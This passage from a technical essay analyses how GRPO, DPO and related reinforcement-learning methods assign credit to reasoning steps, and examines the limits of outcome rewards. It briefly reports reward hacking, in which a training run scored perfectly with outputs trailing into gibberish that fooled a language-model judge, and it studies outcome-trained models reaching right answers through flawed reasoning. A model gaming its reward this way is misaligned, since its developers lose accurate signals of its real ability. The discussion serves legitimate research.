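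Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group does more harm when the reward depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models that predict the probability of an uncertain event. The spread depends on whether the event happened, so the division gives the two outcomes different weights, and the model becomes overconfident. A leave-one-out baseline without the division avoids this.

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong cause another difficulty. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate over all groups, but not over the mixed groups that the model learns from. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, the average mean among mixed groups of eight is about 15%. They argue that right answers to hard questions therefore get too little weight, and that dividing by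 the standard deviation doesn't fix this. This distortion is also between questions. Uniform groups contribute nothing to the update whether or not training keeps them, so leaving them out only multiplies a question's average update by a constant.

Dividing by length can reverse what the model learns about a step, because the length depends on what the model writes after it. Suppose a partial trace already has a 90% chance of success, and the model can either finish at 100 tokens or add a check that raises the chance to 95% but doubles the length. With a baseline of 0.5, the average weight per token is 0.4/100, or 0.004, for finishing and 0.45/200, or 0.00225, for checking. Finishing gets the larger weight, so the model learns to skip a check that would have helped.

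Clipping breaks the equality because it removes some tokens' contributions and keeps others. The 2026 study of key factors found that clipping can change the direction of the update as well as its size. Clipping has no effect when training makes only one update per batch.

A related problem arises when the traces come from an older policy, because their outcomes reflect how that policy would have continued. GRPO's probability ratio corrects for the change in the current token's probability, but not for changes in the probability of the text before or after it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists the outdated policy among GRPO's biases and reports much better performance after switching to RLOO on fresh samples. GRPO can still be useful with stale data, though. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a simplified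 form of GRPO without the usual assumption that traces come from the current policy.

### Why the proof doesn't cover DPO's fixed pairs

DPO's first update averages in the same way, and it follows the policy gradient if developers sample the pairs from the model itself. In the running example, the sign error appears in about 4% of right traces and 36% of wrong ones, or about 4 chosen and 36 rejected traces in 100 pairs. The first update gives each chosen trace a weight of +0.05 and each rejected trace −0.05, so the error's net weight is (4 − 36) × 0.05, or −1.6, and DPO also teaches the model to avoid it.

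After the first update, the proof no longer applies. It requires each step to appear in the data as often as the current policy would write it, and to be followed by that policy's own continuations. A fixed dataset meets neither condition once the model has changed. DPO's weight also contains the factor σ(−m), which can't serve as a baseline because it depends on every token in both traces. When the traces come from other models, as in Olmo 3, the proof doesn't cover even the first update.

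### A whole response as one action

Some researchers reject the premise that a method should divide credit among tokens. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model's response is better described as a single action, because the reward arrives only after the last token and each token changes the text in a completely predictable way. In this description, the only decision is which response to give to the prompt, and applying the same weight to every token gives the exact update rather than an approximation.

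They also argue that noise matters less than reinforcement-learning theory would suggest. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point, so its updates are less erratic than those of a randomly initialized model. In their tests with PPO, rewards rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1, which makes training rely less on the value network's intermediate predictions.

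The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response. The first two columns use Pythia-6.9B and the third uses Llama-7B.

| Method | Weight | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | One per response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | One per response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline | Different for each token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
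| PPO | Different for each token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | One per response in a pair | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The closest comparison is between the second and third rows, where a learned baseline at every token did no better than a single moving average of past rewards. RLOO probably beat both more because it draws several samples per prompt than because it treats the response as one action.

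These results don't settle the question for reasoning. The Llama models' replies averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, depending on the method, and a learned reward model scored them. Far more noise can accumulate over a trace of 23,000 tokens. Even if we treat the response as one action, the chance of success still changes along the trace. Ignoring those changes introduces no bias, as the proof above also shows, but it may be inefficient.

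### The tree inside a group

Uniform and exact credit are equal on average over endless sampling. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a related result for a single group. Traces in a group that begin with the same tokens form a tree, which branches wherever they diverge. By the theorem, GRPO's loss equals that of a method that scores each stretch of the tree by the average outcome of the traces passing through it.

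Suppose a group of six traces for the running example, A to F, begin with the same set-up. A, B and C then make the sign error in the same words, and only A recovers. D, E and F expand the bracket correctly, also in the same words, but F makes a mistake later. Three of the six answers are right, so the group mean is 0.5.

| Stretch of the tree | Traces | Average outcome | Weight after subtracting the mean |
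|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | All six | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign error | A, B, C | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Correct expansion | D, E, F | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Correction and answer | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| Error carried to the end | B and C, separately | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rest of a right solution | D and E, separately | 1 | +0.5 |
| Rest with a later slip | F | 0 | −0.5 |

A shared token has the same gradient in every trace that contains it. The proof relies on this fact, as does the cancellation in DPO. For the sign error, GRPO adds +0.5 from A and −0.5 each from B and C, for a total of −0.5. Giving the token their average, about −0.17, in each trace produces the same total. GRPO doesn't need to compute the tree because the ordinary update already does this addition.

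Sullivan and Koller assume that training averages the loss over all tokens in the group, as DAPO does, and makes one update per batch. Under GRPO's original division by each trace's length, a short successful trace could outweigh two long failed ones even on the opening they share. With only one update per batch, clipping never takes effect.

To find out how often such trees occur, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. With groups of six traces, all but 12 of 6,700 trees branched beyond the initial split. With groups of 36, all 1,100 did. The depth of the trees and the proportion of tokens in shared stretches both rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off. But a tree counts as branching if just two traces agree for one token longer than the whole group does, so a high count is easy to reach.

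The tree also led them to what they consider a flaw. A stretch that three traces share counts three times in the loss. If its weight is positive, GRPO reinforces an already common opening and explores less. If its weight is negative, GRPO can lower the probability of an opening that led to the best trace in the group. Their modification, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of traces that share the token up to that point. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in PPO.)

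The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | KL setting β | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

On average, λ-GRPO passed GRPO's best validation accuracy by more than 10% in less than half as many training steps, with almost no extra computation. But the evidence comes from two small models and one training set. GRPO made one of the models worse than before training, so it was a weak baseline for that model, and the margin of error on AIME 2024 alone is about 9 percentage points for the Qwen models.

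The theory behind the change is also open to question. In the example tree, the sign error loses probability, as it should, even though A contains it and succeeds. The policy gradient must weight each option by how often the policy writes it, or the offsets no longer cancel. Dividing by the number of traces removes that weighting. If λ-GRPO works better in practice, that may be because it keeps the model exploring, not because its credit is more accurate.

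### After the traces diverge

Once a trace has separated from all the others, the average outcome on its branch is its own outcome, so the hidden process reward model gives every later token the same score. In the example, A's correction and last line both get +0.5, although their exact advantages are +0.8 and +0.1.

In long traces, most tokens probably lie beyond that point. At the 95% agreement rate used earlier for DPO's pairs, two traces share 19 tokens on average. A trace in a group of six would share about 44 tokens with its closest match, and one in a group of 36 would share about 80, which is 2% of a 4,000-token trace. At 99% agreement, the figure for the group of 36 would rise to about 410 tokens, or 10%, which fits the finding that overlap grows as a model becomes more certain. The decisive steps of a long solution may still come much later.

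The scores on shared stretches are also rough because they average so few outcomes. Suppose three traces share a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. There is a 35% chance that at most one of them succeeds, which would give this helpful step a negative weight against a baseline of 0.5. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) reports the same weakness in methods that deliberately sample continuations to score steps. On a practical budget, these methods often get the sign of a step's score wrong, and they do worse than GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

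GRPO can still learn about steps that no two traces share word for word. Its expected update is right whether or not any text repeats, and different wordings share the network's parameters, so an update to one can affect the others. If 18 traces make the sign error in 18 different ways and fail, each trace's update lowers the probability of its own version. Together, these updates can make the error less likely in general if the network represents the versions similarly, but Sullivan and Koller's theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

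## How much is lost by giving one signal per trace

Uniform credit gives the right update on average, but with a limited number of traces, the estimate can still be too noisy to use. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, made this complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more probable, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number. A person who had solved the problem would go back over it and judge which parts went well.

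Karpathy still thinks that earlier methods, which could only imitate people, were much worse. He also told Patel that scores for each step haven't become standard, for much the same reasons that DeepSeek gave. Partial credit is hard to automate, and a language model judge can be fooled. In one training run he recalled, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which got full marks because nothing like it was in the judge's training data.

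His argument combines three claims:

- Training receives one number per trace.
- It applies that number to every token.
- Learning is therefore noisy and slow.

Every method that only checks final answers, including PPO with its value network, is limited to one number per trace. GRPO and DPO apply that number equally to every token. This is a design choice, and only the loss it causes should be attributed to them in particular.

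Karpathy's description also leaves out the effect of the failed attempts. In a GRPO group of 100 traces with three right answers, each right trace gets a weight of +5.7 and each wrong one gets −0.18. A mistaken step that appears in one right trace therefore becomes less likely overall if it also appears in at least 33 of the 97 wrong ones.

### At most one bit per trace

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether a trace succeeded provides on average

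h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 when it succeeds one time in 100. When failure is almost certain, seeing another failure teaches very little. A DPO pair with one right and one wrong trace also carries at most 1 bit, namely which of the two is right.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares learning from one reward per trace with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a model can learn at most roughly 16 bits from each token. Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, because it can already predict much of the text. A right-or-wrong reward for a reasoning trace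 of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from pre-training. The gap is about a hundred times larger for long tasks in which a model generates a million tokens before the result is checked.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, some of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning, and a reward for partial success could carry more than 1 bit. His best guess is that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it teaches the trained tasks in depth, at the expense of breadth.

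In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds that the information per sample depends on how often the model succeeds. He simplifies the problem to guessing a single token. In supervised learning, the training signal is the correct token, which conveys −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. In reinforcement learning, the signal only indicates whether the model's own guess was right.

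| Chance of a right guess | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

One formula measures how surprising a particular answer is, and the other measures how uncertain the verdict is on average. The last row therefore can't mean that a verdict is more informative than the answer, since anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the guess was right. Reinforcement learning is still at a disadvantage at low success rates. Patel argues that a model starting from nothing would spend most of its training at low success rates, because each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation.

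Low success rates also make the updates erratic. At a success rate of 1%, a GRPO group of 64 traces contains no right answer 53% of the time and provides no learning signal. If it contains exactly one, every token in that trace gets a weight of +7.9, so the update depends heavily on whatever that trace happened to contain.

Patel also considers the objection that the few bits from reinforcement learning are very valuable because they concern the task itself, whereas pre-training mostly teaches what internet text looks like. Existing text also seldom contains the kind of thinking that would show a model how to correct its own mistakes. Patel answers that a model only gets these bits once its success rate is reasonably high.

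Reasoning models usually start from a pre-trained model that has already reached that range. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. If every question had the average success rate, a trace would have provided 0.62 bits at the start and 0.76 at the end. The true figures are lower because some questions are much harder than others, but they needn't be close to zero.

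None of these calculations compares uniform credit with step-specific credit. A method that divides the reward more cleverly still gets the same single bit from the answer check, and it needs more checks to get more information. In the running example, the chance of success just after the sign error is 0.1, so ten continuations from that point would provide up to 4.7 bits about it, but the model would have to write ten more endings.

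### Noise from the other steps

A simple example shows what is lost by applying the same reward to every token. Suppose a trace has T steps, and at each step the model independently picks, with equal probability, either a good option that adds d to the final score or a bad one that adds nothing. Each step adds d²/4 to the variance of the score, so the total variance is Td²/4 and each step explains 1/T of the variation in outcomes.

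To find out whether the good option at one step helps, we can compare the average score of traces that contain it with the average of those that don't. GRPO's update makes this comparison implicitly when it adds up the weights of all the traces. The expected difference is d. The other steps add noise, and with N traces the standard error of the difference is about

d √( (T − 1) / N )

The difference is twice as large as its standard error when N = 4(T − 1). This requires 76 traces for 20 steps, 396 for 100 steps and 3,996 for 1,000 steps. The number of traces grows in proportion to the length of the trace, though the same traces test all the steps at once. With an exact score for each step, one trace with each option would be enough.

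A good baseline removes part of the noise without scoring individual steps. If we subtract the exact value just before each step from the final score, the effects of earlier steps drop out and only later steps add noise. In a trace of 20 steps, the first step still needs 76 traces, but the tenth needs only 40, and the last has no noise left. The average number of traces needed per step falls by half.

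Mishra and colleagues attribute a "credit assignment failure" to giving rewards only for outcomes. Their derivation first reaches the weight R − V(sₜ), which changes along the trace. It then replaces V(sₜ) with V(s₀), the value at the start, at every position, which makes the weights uniform. Keeping V(sₜ) would give different steps different weights from the same outcome reward, as PPO does at λ = 1.

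The simple model overstates the loss for traces in which a few steps decide the outcome. In the running example, the policy makes the sign error one time in five, and the error lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. Whether the policy makes this error explains 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 of the total variance of 0.25, or 16%, about as much as one of six equally important steps. Roughly a dozen traces, two or three of them containing the error, would be enough to detect the error's effect at the same threshold of two standard errors.

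Counting every token as a step would also exaggerate the noise. A trace of 23,000 tokens contains far fewer real decisions, because the model gave most of the tokens a probability near 1 and they vary little between traces. However, the calculation assumes that we can recognize the same step in different traces, even when the wording differs.

### How varied the gradients are

Mishra and colleagues also argue that uniform credit restricts how a model can change. They trained Nemotron-4B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight traces, using three random seeds. Every 50 updates, they recorded what each trace contributed to the gradient in selected layers and stacked these contributions as the rows of a matrix. They then calculated its effective rank, which roughly counts the independent directions among the rows:

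effective rank = (Σ σₖ)² / Σ σₖ²

Here σₖ are the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along each direction. The effective rank stayed at about 2 for all three group sizes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that each update moves the model in only about two directions, however many traces are in the group.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. GRPO adds the rows together, so the update for each question is a single direction, whatever the matrix's rank. When rewards are 1 or 0, the sum points from the average gradient of the wrong traces to the average gradient of the right ones. The rank reflects how similar the traces' gradients are. With a group of two traces, it can't exceed 2 under any method of assigning credit.

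The experiment has no comparison run with step-specific weights, so it can't show that uniform credit caused the low rank. Answers to the same grade-school problem may have similar gradients because the answers resemble one another. The model also learned faster with larger groups, so the additional traces were useful even though the rank didn't rise.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Outcomes may contain more information about steps than uniform credit uses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the trace length.

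Their data is a fixed set of N traces, each with only its total reward. The method divides the traces into two halves. On the first half, it looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards in each trace add up as closely as possible to the known total. It uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, then runs any algorithm designed for such rewards. If K is the number of candidate reward functions, the estimated performance Ĵ of any policy π satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

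|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ T^(3/2) √( C log(K/δ) / N )

It is surprising that this works, because errors in the step rewards could cancel in the total if one step gets too much and another too little. The proof relies on many traces passing through the same state. When each opening that leads to a state occurs with many different endings, an error in the openings can't reliably cancel an error in the endings. A function that gets all the totals right must therefore be nearly consistent on the parts as well.

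The constant C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there more often than the old policy, which produced the data. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the old policy chooses at random, and the new one always picks the right option. If the state records only which step the model has reached, the new policy makes each right choice twice as often as the old one, so C is 2.

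In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the new policy writes the one fully correct trace about a million (2²⁰) times as often as the old one did. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that, at the level of tokens, coverage of states and actions amounts to coverage of whole traces. The bound still holds, but C can grow exponentially with length, so the bound no longer guarantees that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards.

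Even with good coverage, the number of traces the guarantee requires grows with T³, so going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies it by 125. This is a worst-case upper limit, and the number actually needed may be much lower.

The theorem also defines step rewards narrowly, as true rewards that add up to the total. When a program only checks the final answer, every step but the last has a true reward of zero, so data with step rewards would contain no more information than the outcomes. Advantages are the scores that would help with credit assignment, and Jia and colleagues treat them separately. They prove that the advantage under any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using Q-values as step rewards can lead to a worse policy.

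The theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to GRPO's uniform credit, because the theorem's method reconstructs step rewards before it trains the policy and GRPO skips that stage. Still, Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. If they are right, a better algorithm could learn more from the same outcomes.

Their result for DPO does cover an algorithm with one weight per trace. It gives a similar bound if both traces in each pair come from the reference policy, the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences, and training finds the policy that fits them best. This bound has an extra factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the range of the rewards. The exponential e^(2V) is about 7 when V is 1 and about 22,000 when V is 5.

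### When step rewards are exponentially better

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the positive result to models that collect their own data, but also finds a case where it fails. Its algorithm needs only about T times as many traces with outcomes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. It fits the step rewards and the value function together, because fitting the rewards first, as the offline method does, can leave the algorithm stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct its mistake. The guarantee again depends on coverage, this time on whether a single data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do.

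In the case where learning from outcomes fails, each attempt has only two steps, and the rewards depend on d unknown numbers through a fixed formula. With step rewards, an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² attempts. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d to come within 0.1 of the best. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that the problem is as hard as a known one in which almost every choice gives the same reward, so most attempts give no information.

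The proof that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse is sound, but it concerns an artificial problem whose difficulty comes from the shape of the rewards, not the length of the trace. The result applies to every algorithm that receives only total rewards, so it shows a weakness in answer checks as a source of information, not in GRPO's uniform weights specifically.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), claims a smaller gap, with learning from outcomes taking about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, where n is the number of steps. The factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for differences of that size. The claim assumes that different models can reach the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps, which seems reasonable for language models.

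The thesis doesn't prove the factor, however. It states that with N examples the error is at most d·n·ln(N/n)/N with step labels and at least d·n·ln(N)/N with outcomes, where n is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the problem. These bounds are almost the same, differing by a factor of 1.5 for 20 steps and 10,000 examples. In the appendix, the lower bound for outcomes has no logarithm and falls below the upper bound for step labels, so it doesn't establish any advantage for step labels.

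Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after a correction that assumes 5–8% of the PRM800K labels are wrong. With the 20% estimate that Shao and colleagues cite, the corrected prediction would be only 1.9. A measurement at one average length also can't show that the ratio grows as n/ln n. The experiment concerns learning to judge whether a solution is right, which GRPO doesn't need to do when a program checks the answer.

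### Signals that fade with distance

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that outcomes carry exponentially less information about a step the further it is from the end. The paper groups texts with the same meaning into one state and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good state and a bad one. If a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to tell whether step t was good grows as

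(1/η)^(T − t)

If each later step has a 5% chance of repairing a bad trace and a 5% chance of spoiling a good one, the gap in success between good and bad traces shrinks by 10% per step, and η is 0.9², or 0.81. Judging a step 20 steps before the end then takes about 68 times as many traces as judging one at the end, and judging a step 50 steps before the end takes about 38,000 times as many. Checking the partial solution halfway through those 50 steps would reduce the 38,000 to about 190. Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks are best when the signal fades at a constant rate.

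But when later steps blur the effect of an early step, they also make that step less important. The step's advantage is its effect on the chance of success, which shrinks along with the signal. In the example, a step 50 steps before the end retains only 0.5% of its original effect. Outcomes are weak evidence of whether such a step was correct, but ignoring it in training also does little harm to the accuracy of the model's final answers, unless many small effects add up.

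If the model never corrects its mistakes, the signal needn't fade much. A trace with an error always fails, and a trace that has been correct so far succeeds at least as often as the model does overall. If the model solves the problem half the time, even an error in the first step would be detectable after a few traces. An early mistake is hard to detect in this case only if the model hardly ever succeeds.

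Emadi's bound also applies only to tests that use final outcomes and ignore the text in between. A learner that recognized the same mathematical state in different traces could first learn which late states lead to right answers and then work backwards. PPO's value network is meant to do this, and the bound doesn't rule it out.

Emadi argues that larger groups, as in GRPO, help little, because 500 traces from the same starting point are worth only about five independent ones if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2. But this limit doesn't apply to comparing steps within a question. GRPO samples the traces in a group independently from the same model, so their outcomes are uncorrelated once we fix the question and the model. The outcomes often agree because the question is easy or hard for that model. The limit does apply to learning about questions in general, since 500 traces for one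 question can't replace traces for many different ones.

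## Flawed steps in successful traces and sound steps in failed ones

Uniform credit rewards flawed steps in successful traces and penalizes sound steps in failed ones, though these errors largely cancel over many traces. But some flawed steps raise the chance of a right answer. If a model abandons a derivation and guesses, and its guesses are usually right, guessing has a positive advantage, and even a method that credited every step exactly would reinforce it. More accurate credit would address Karpathy's complaint, which was about wrong turns that merely came before a right answer, but discouraging these guesses requires a different reward.

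### Early studies of reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on final answers reasons worse than one trained on written solutions. They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One imitated human solutions, and the other learned by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes many solutions and then trains on those with right answers. Annotators checked the steps of 200 solutions with right answers from each version for mistakes.

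| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers alone | 23.5% | 19.8% |

One solution from the last version reached the right number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues didn't measure this version's reasoning errors before training, so we can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning damaged its reasoning. The first two rows do give a before-and-after comparison, but the rise from 11.4% to 12.1% isn't statistically significant. The annotators also disagreed a lot, and the 19.8% drops to 7.9% if both have to find an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

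Final answers still carried information about the steps. A reward model trained only to predict whether the answer would be right matched human step labels 85% of the time but actual outcomes only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that sound steps were easier for the model to recognize than right answers. When this kind of reward model was used to choose among 96 solutions from a language model, reasoning errors fell to 12.4% if the language model had been trained on final answers alone, and to 5.5% if its training had used the reward model's scores in place of answer checks.

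Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems, with models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM picked a correct solution from many candidates on 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers did. In a smaller experiment, they trained reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from a strong PRM than from an answer check. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct.

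However, they never trained the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so their study shows that such solutions mislead reward models but doesn't show whether outcome training produces more of them. Both studies also predate models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

### When outcome training favors sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO-style training improves reasoning without checking it. They were responding to a puzzling finding about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. Given enough attempts, a base model often solves as many problems as it does after reinforcement learning, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

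Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers were lucky. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead for every K (the number of attempts) up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Because the judge could make mistakes, they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

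They also give a short proof. Let c be the share of traces with sound reasoning, u the chance that a sound trace gets the right answer, and v the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is cu + (1 − c)v. Subtracting it gives the average weight, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

sound traces: u − [cu + (1 − c)v] = (1 − c)(u − v)

unsound traces: v − [cu + (1 − c)v] = −c(u − v)

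If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so that u > v, sound traces have a positive weight on average and unsound ones a negative weight. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound reasoning. They acknowledge that the assumption u > v can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

The formula also shows that learning stalls once flawed traces succeed nearly as often as sound ones, because u − v is then close to zero and the answer check provides almost no training signal for better reasoning. In the paper's DAPO run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training. But after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

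### Guesses, coincidences and weak checkers

The assumption looks safe at first, because a complete and correct derivation almost always ends in the right answer. But the proof sorts traces by how they turned out, and a model has to choose an approach before it knows whether its reasoning will be sound. Suppose it starts a full derivation half the time and otherwise guesses a pattern from a few small cases:

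| Approach | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 40% | Whenever the answer is right | −0.15 |
| Guess from small cases | 70% | Never | +0.15 |

Here u is 1 and v is 0.44, so the assumption holds. Sound traces average +0.45 and unsound ones −0.11, as the proof requires. Yet training makes the model start fewer derivations and guess more often. Sound solutions then become rarer unless the model also quickly learns to avoid mistakes in its derivations. If derivations later succeed 90% of the time, the mean reward rises to 0.8 and guessing gets a weight of −0.1.

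In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge and found flawed reasoning behind 20–40% of right answers from three models. Such answers were most common on problems the model seldom solved. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. Wen and colleagues report steady improvement instead, and the two results are hard to reconcile because the studies also used different models and judges.

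When Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions with right answers as failures, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Their method therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. With these rewards, flawed solutions keep a positive weight until sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. But their definition of a flawed solution includes any trace with a right answer and an invalid step. Applied literally, it would penalize the running example, including the correction that led to the right answer.

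*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards reached right answers through unsound reasoning.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
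| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right result after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Training on varied problems should discourage cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, because cancelling shared digits fails for nearly every other fraction. It may not discourage skipping a check or trusting a pattern, because these habits often give the right answer in competition problems.

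Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. These results show only a correlation between miracle steps and memorization.

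A weak checker can also raise v by accepting unsound work. In an example from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a language model judged a student's solution completely correct because the final area was right, but an expert gave it 9 out of 14 because steps were missing. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, Llama 4 Maverick's scores came to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3's to 72.2%, against a human consensus of 67.7%.

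In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models gave 117 right answers, of which 49.6% had sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems did. The graders required every step to follow logically, a standard that neither model's outcome reward had enforced. Unsound solutions were common, but the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning made them more common, because it didn't compare the models with their versions from before that training.

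### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a learned model that still gives each solution a single score, from 0 to 10, based on a list of criteria for that problem. On the 2024 AIME, the chance that 1,024 attempts included at least one sound solution with the right answer rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions showed more steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and judged the results, but a check against human graders found no bias toward the new method.

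DeepSeek changed the reward for similar reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a right answer can come from faulty logic or lucky errors, and that proof problems often have no final answer to check. The grading guidelines in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) add that the conclusion of a proof problem is usually given or easy to guess. Nearly any attempt would therefore pass a check of the conclusion alone. Models trained on final answers were also poor at checking proofs, and often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

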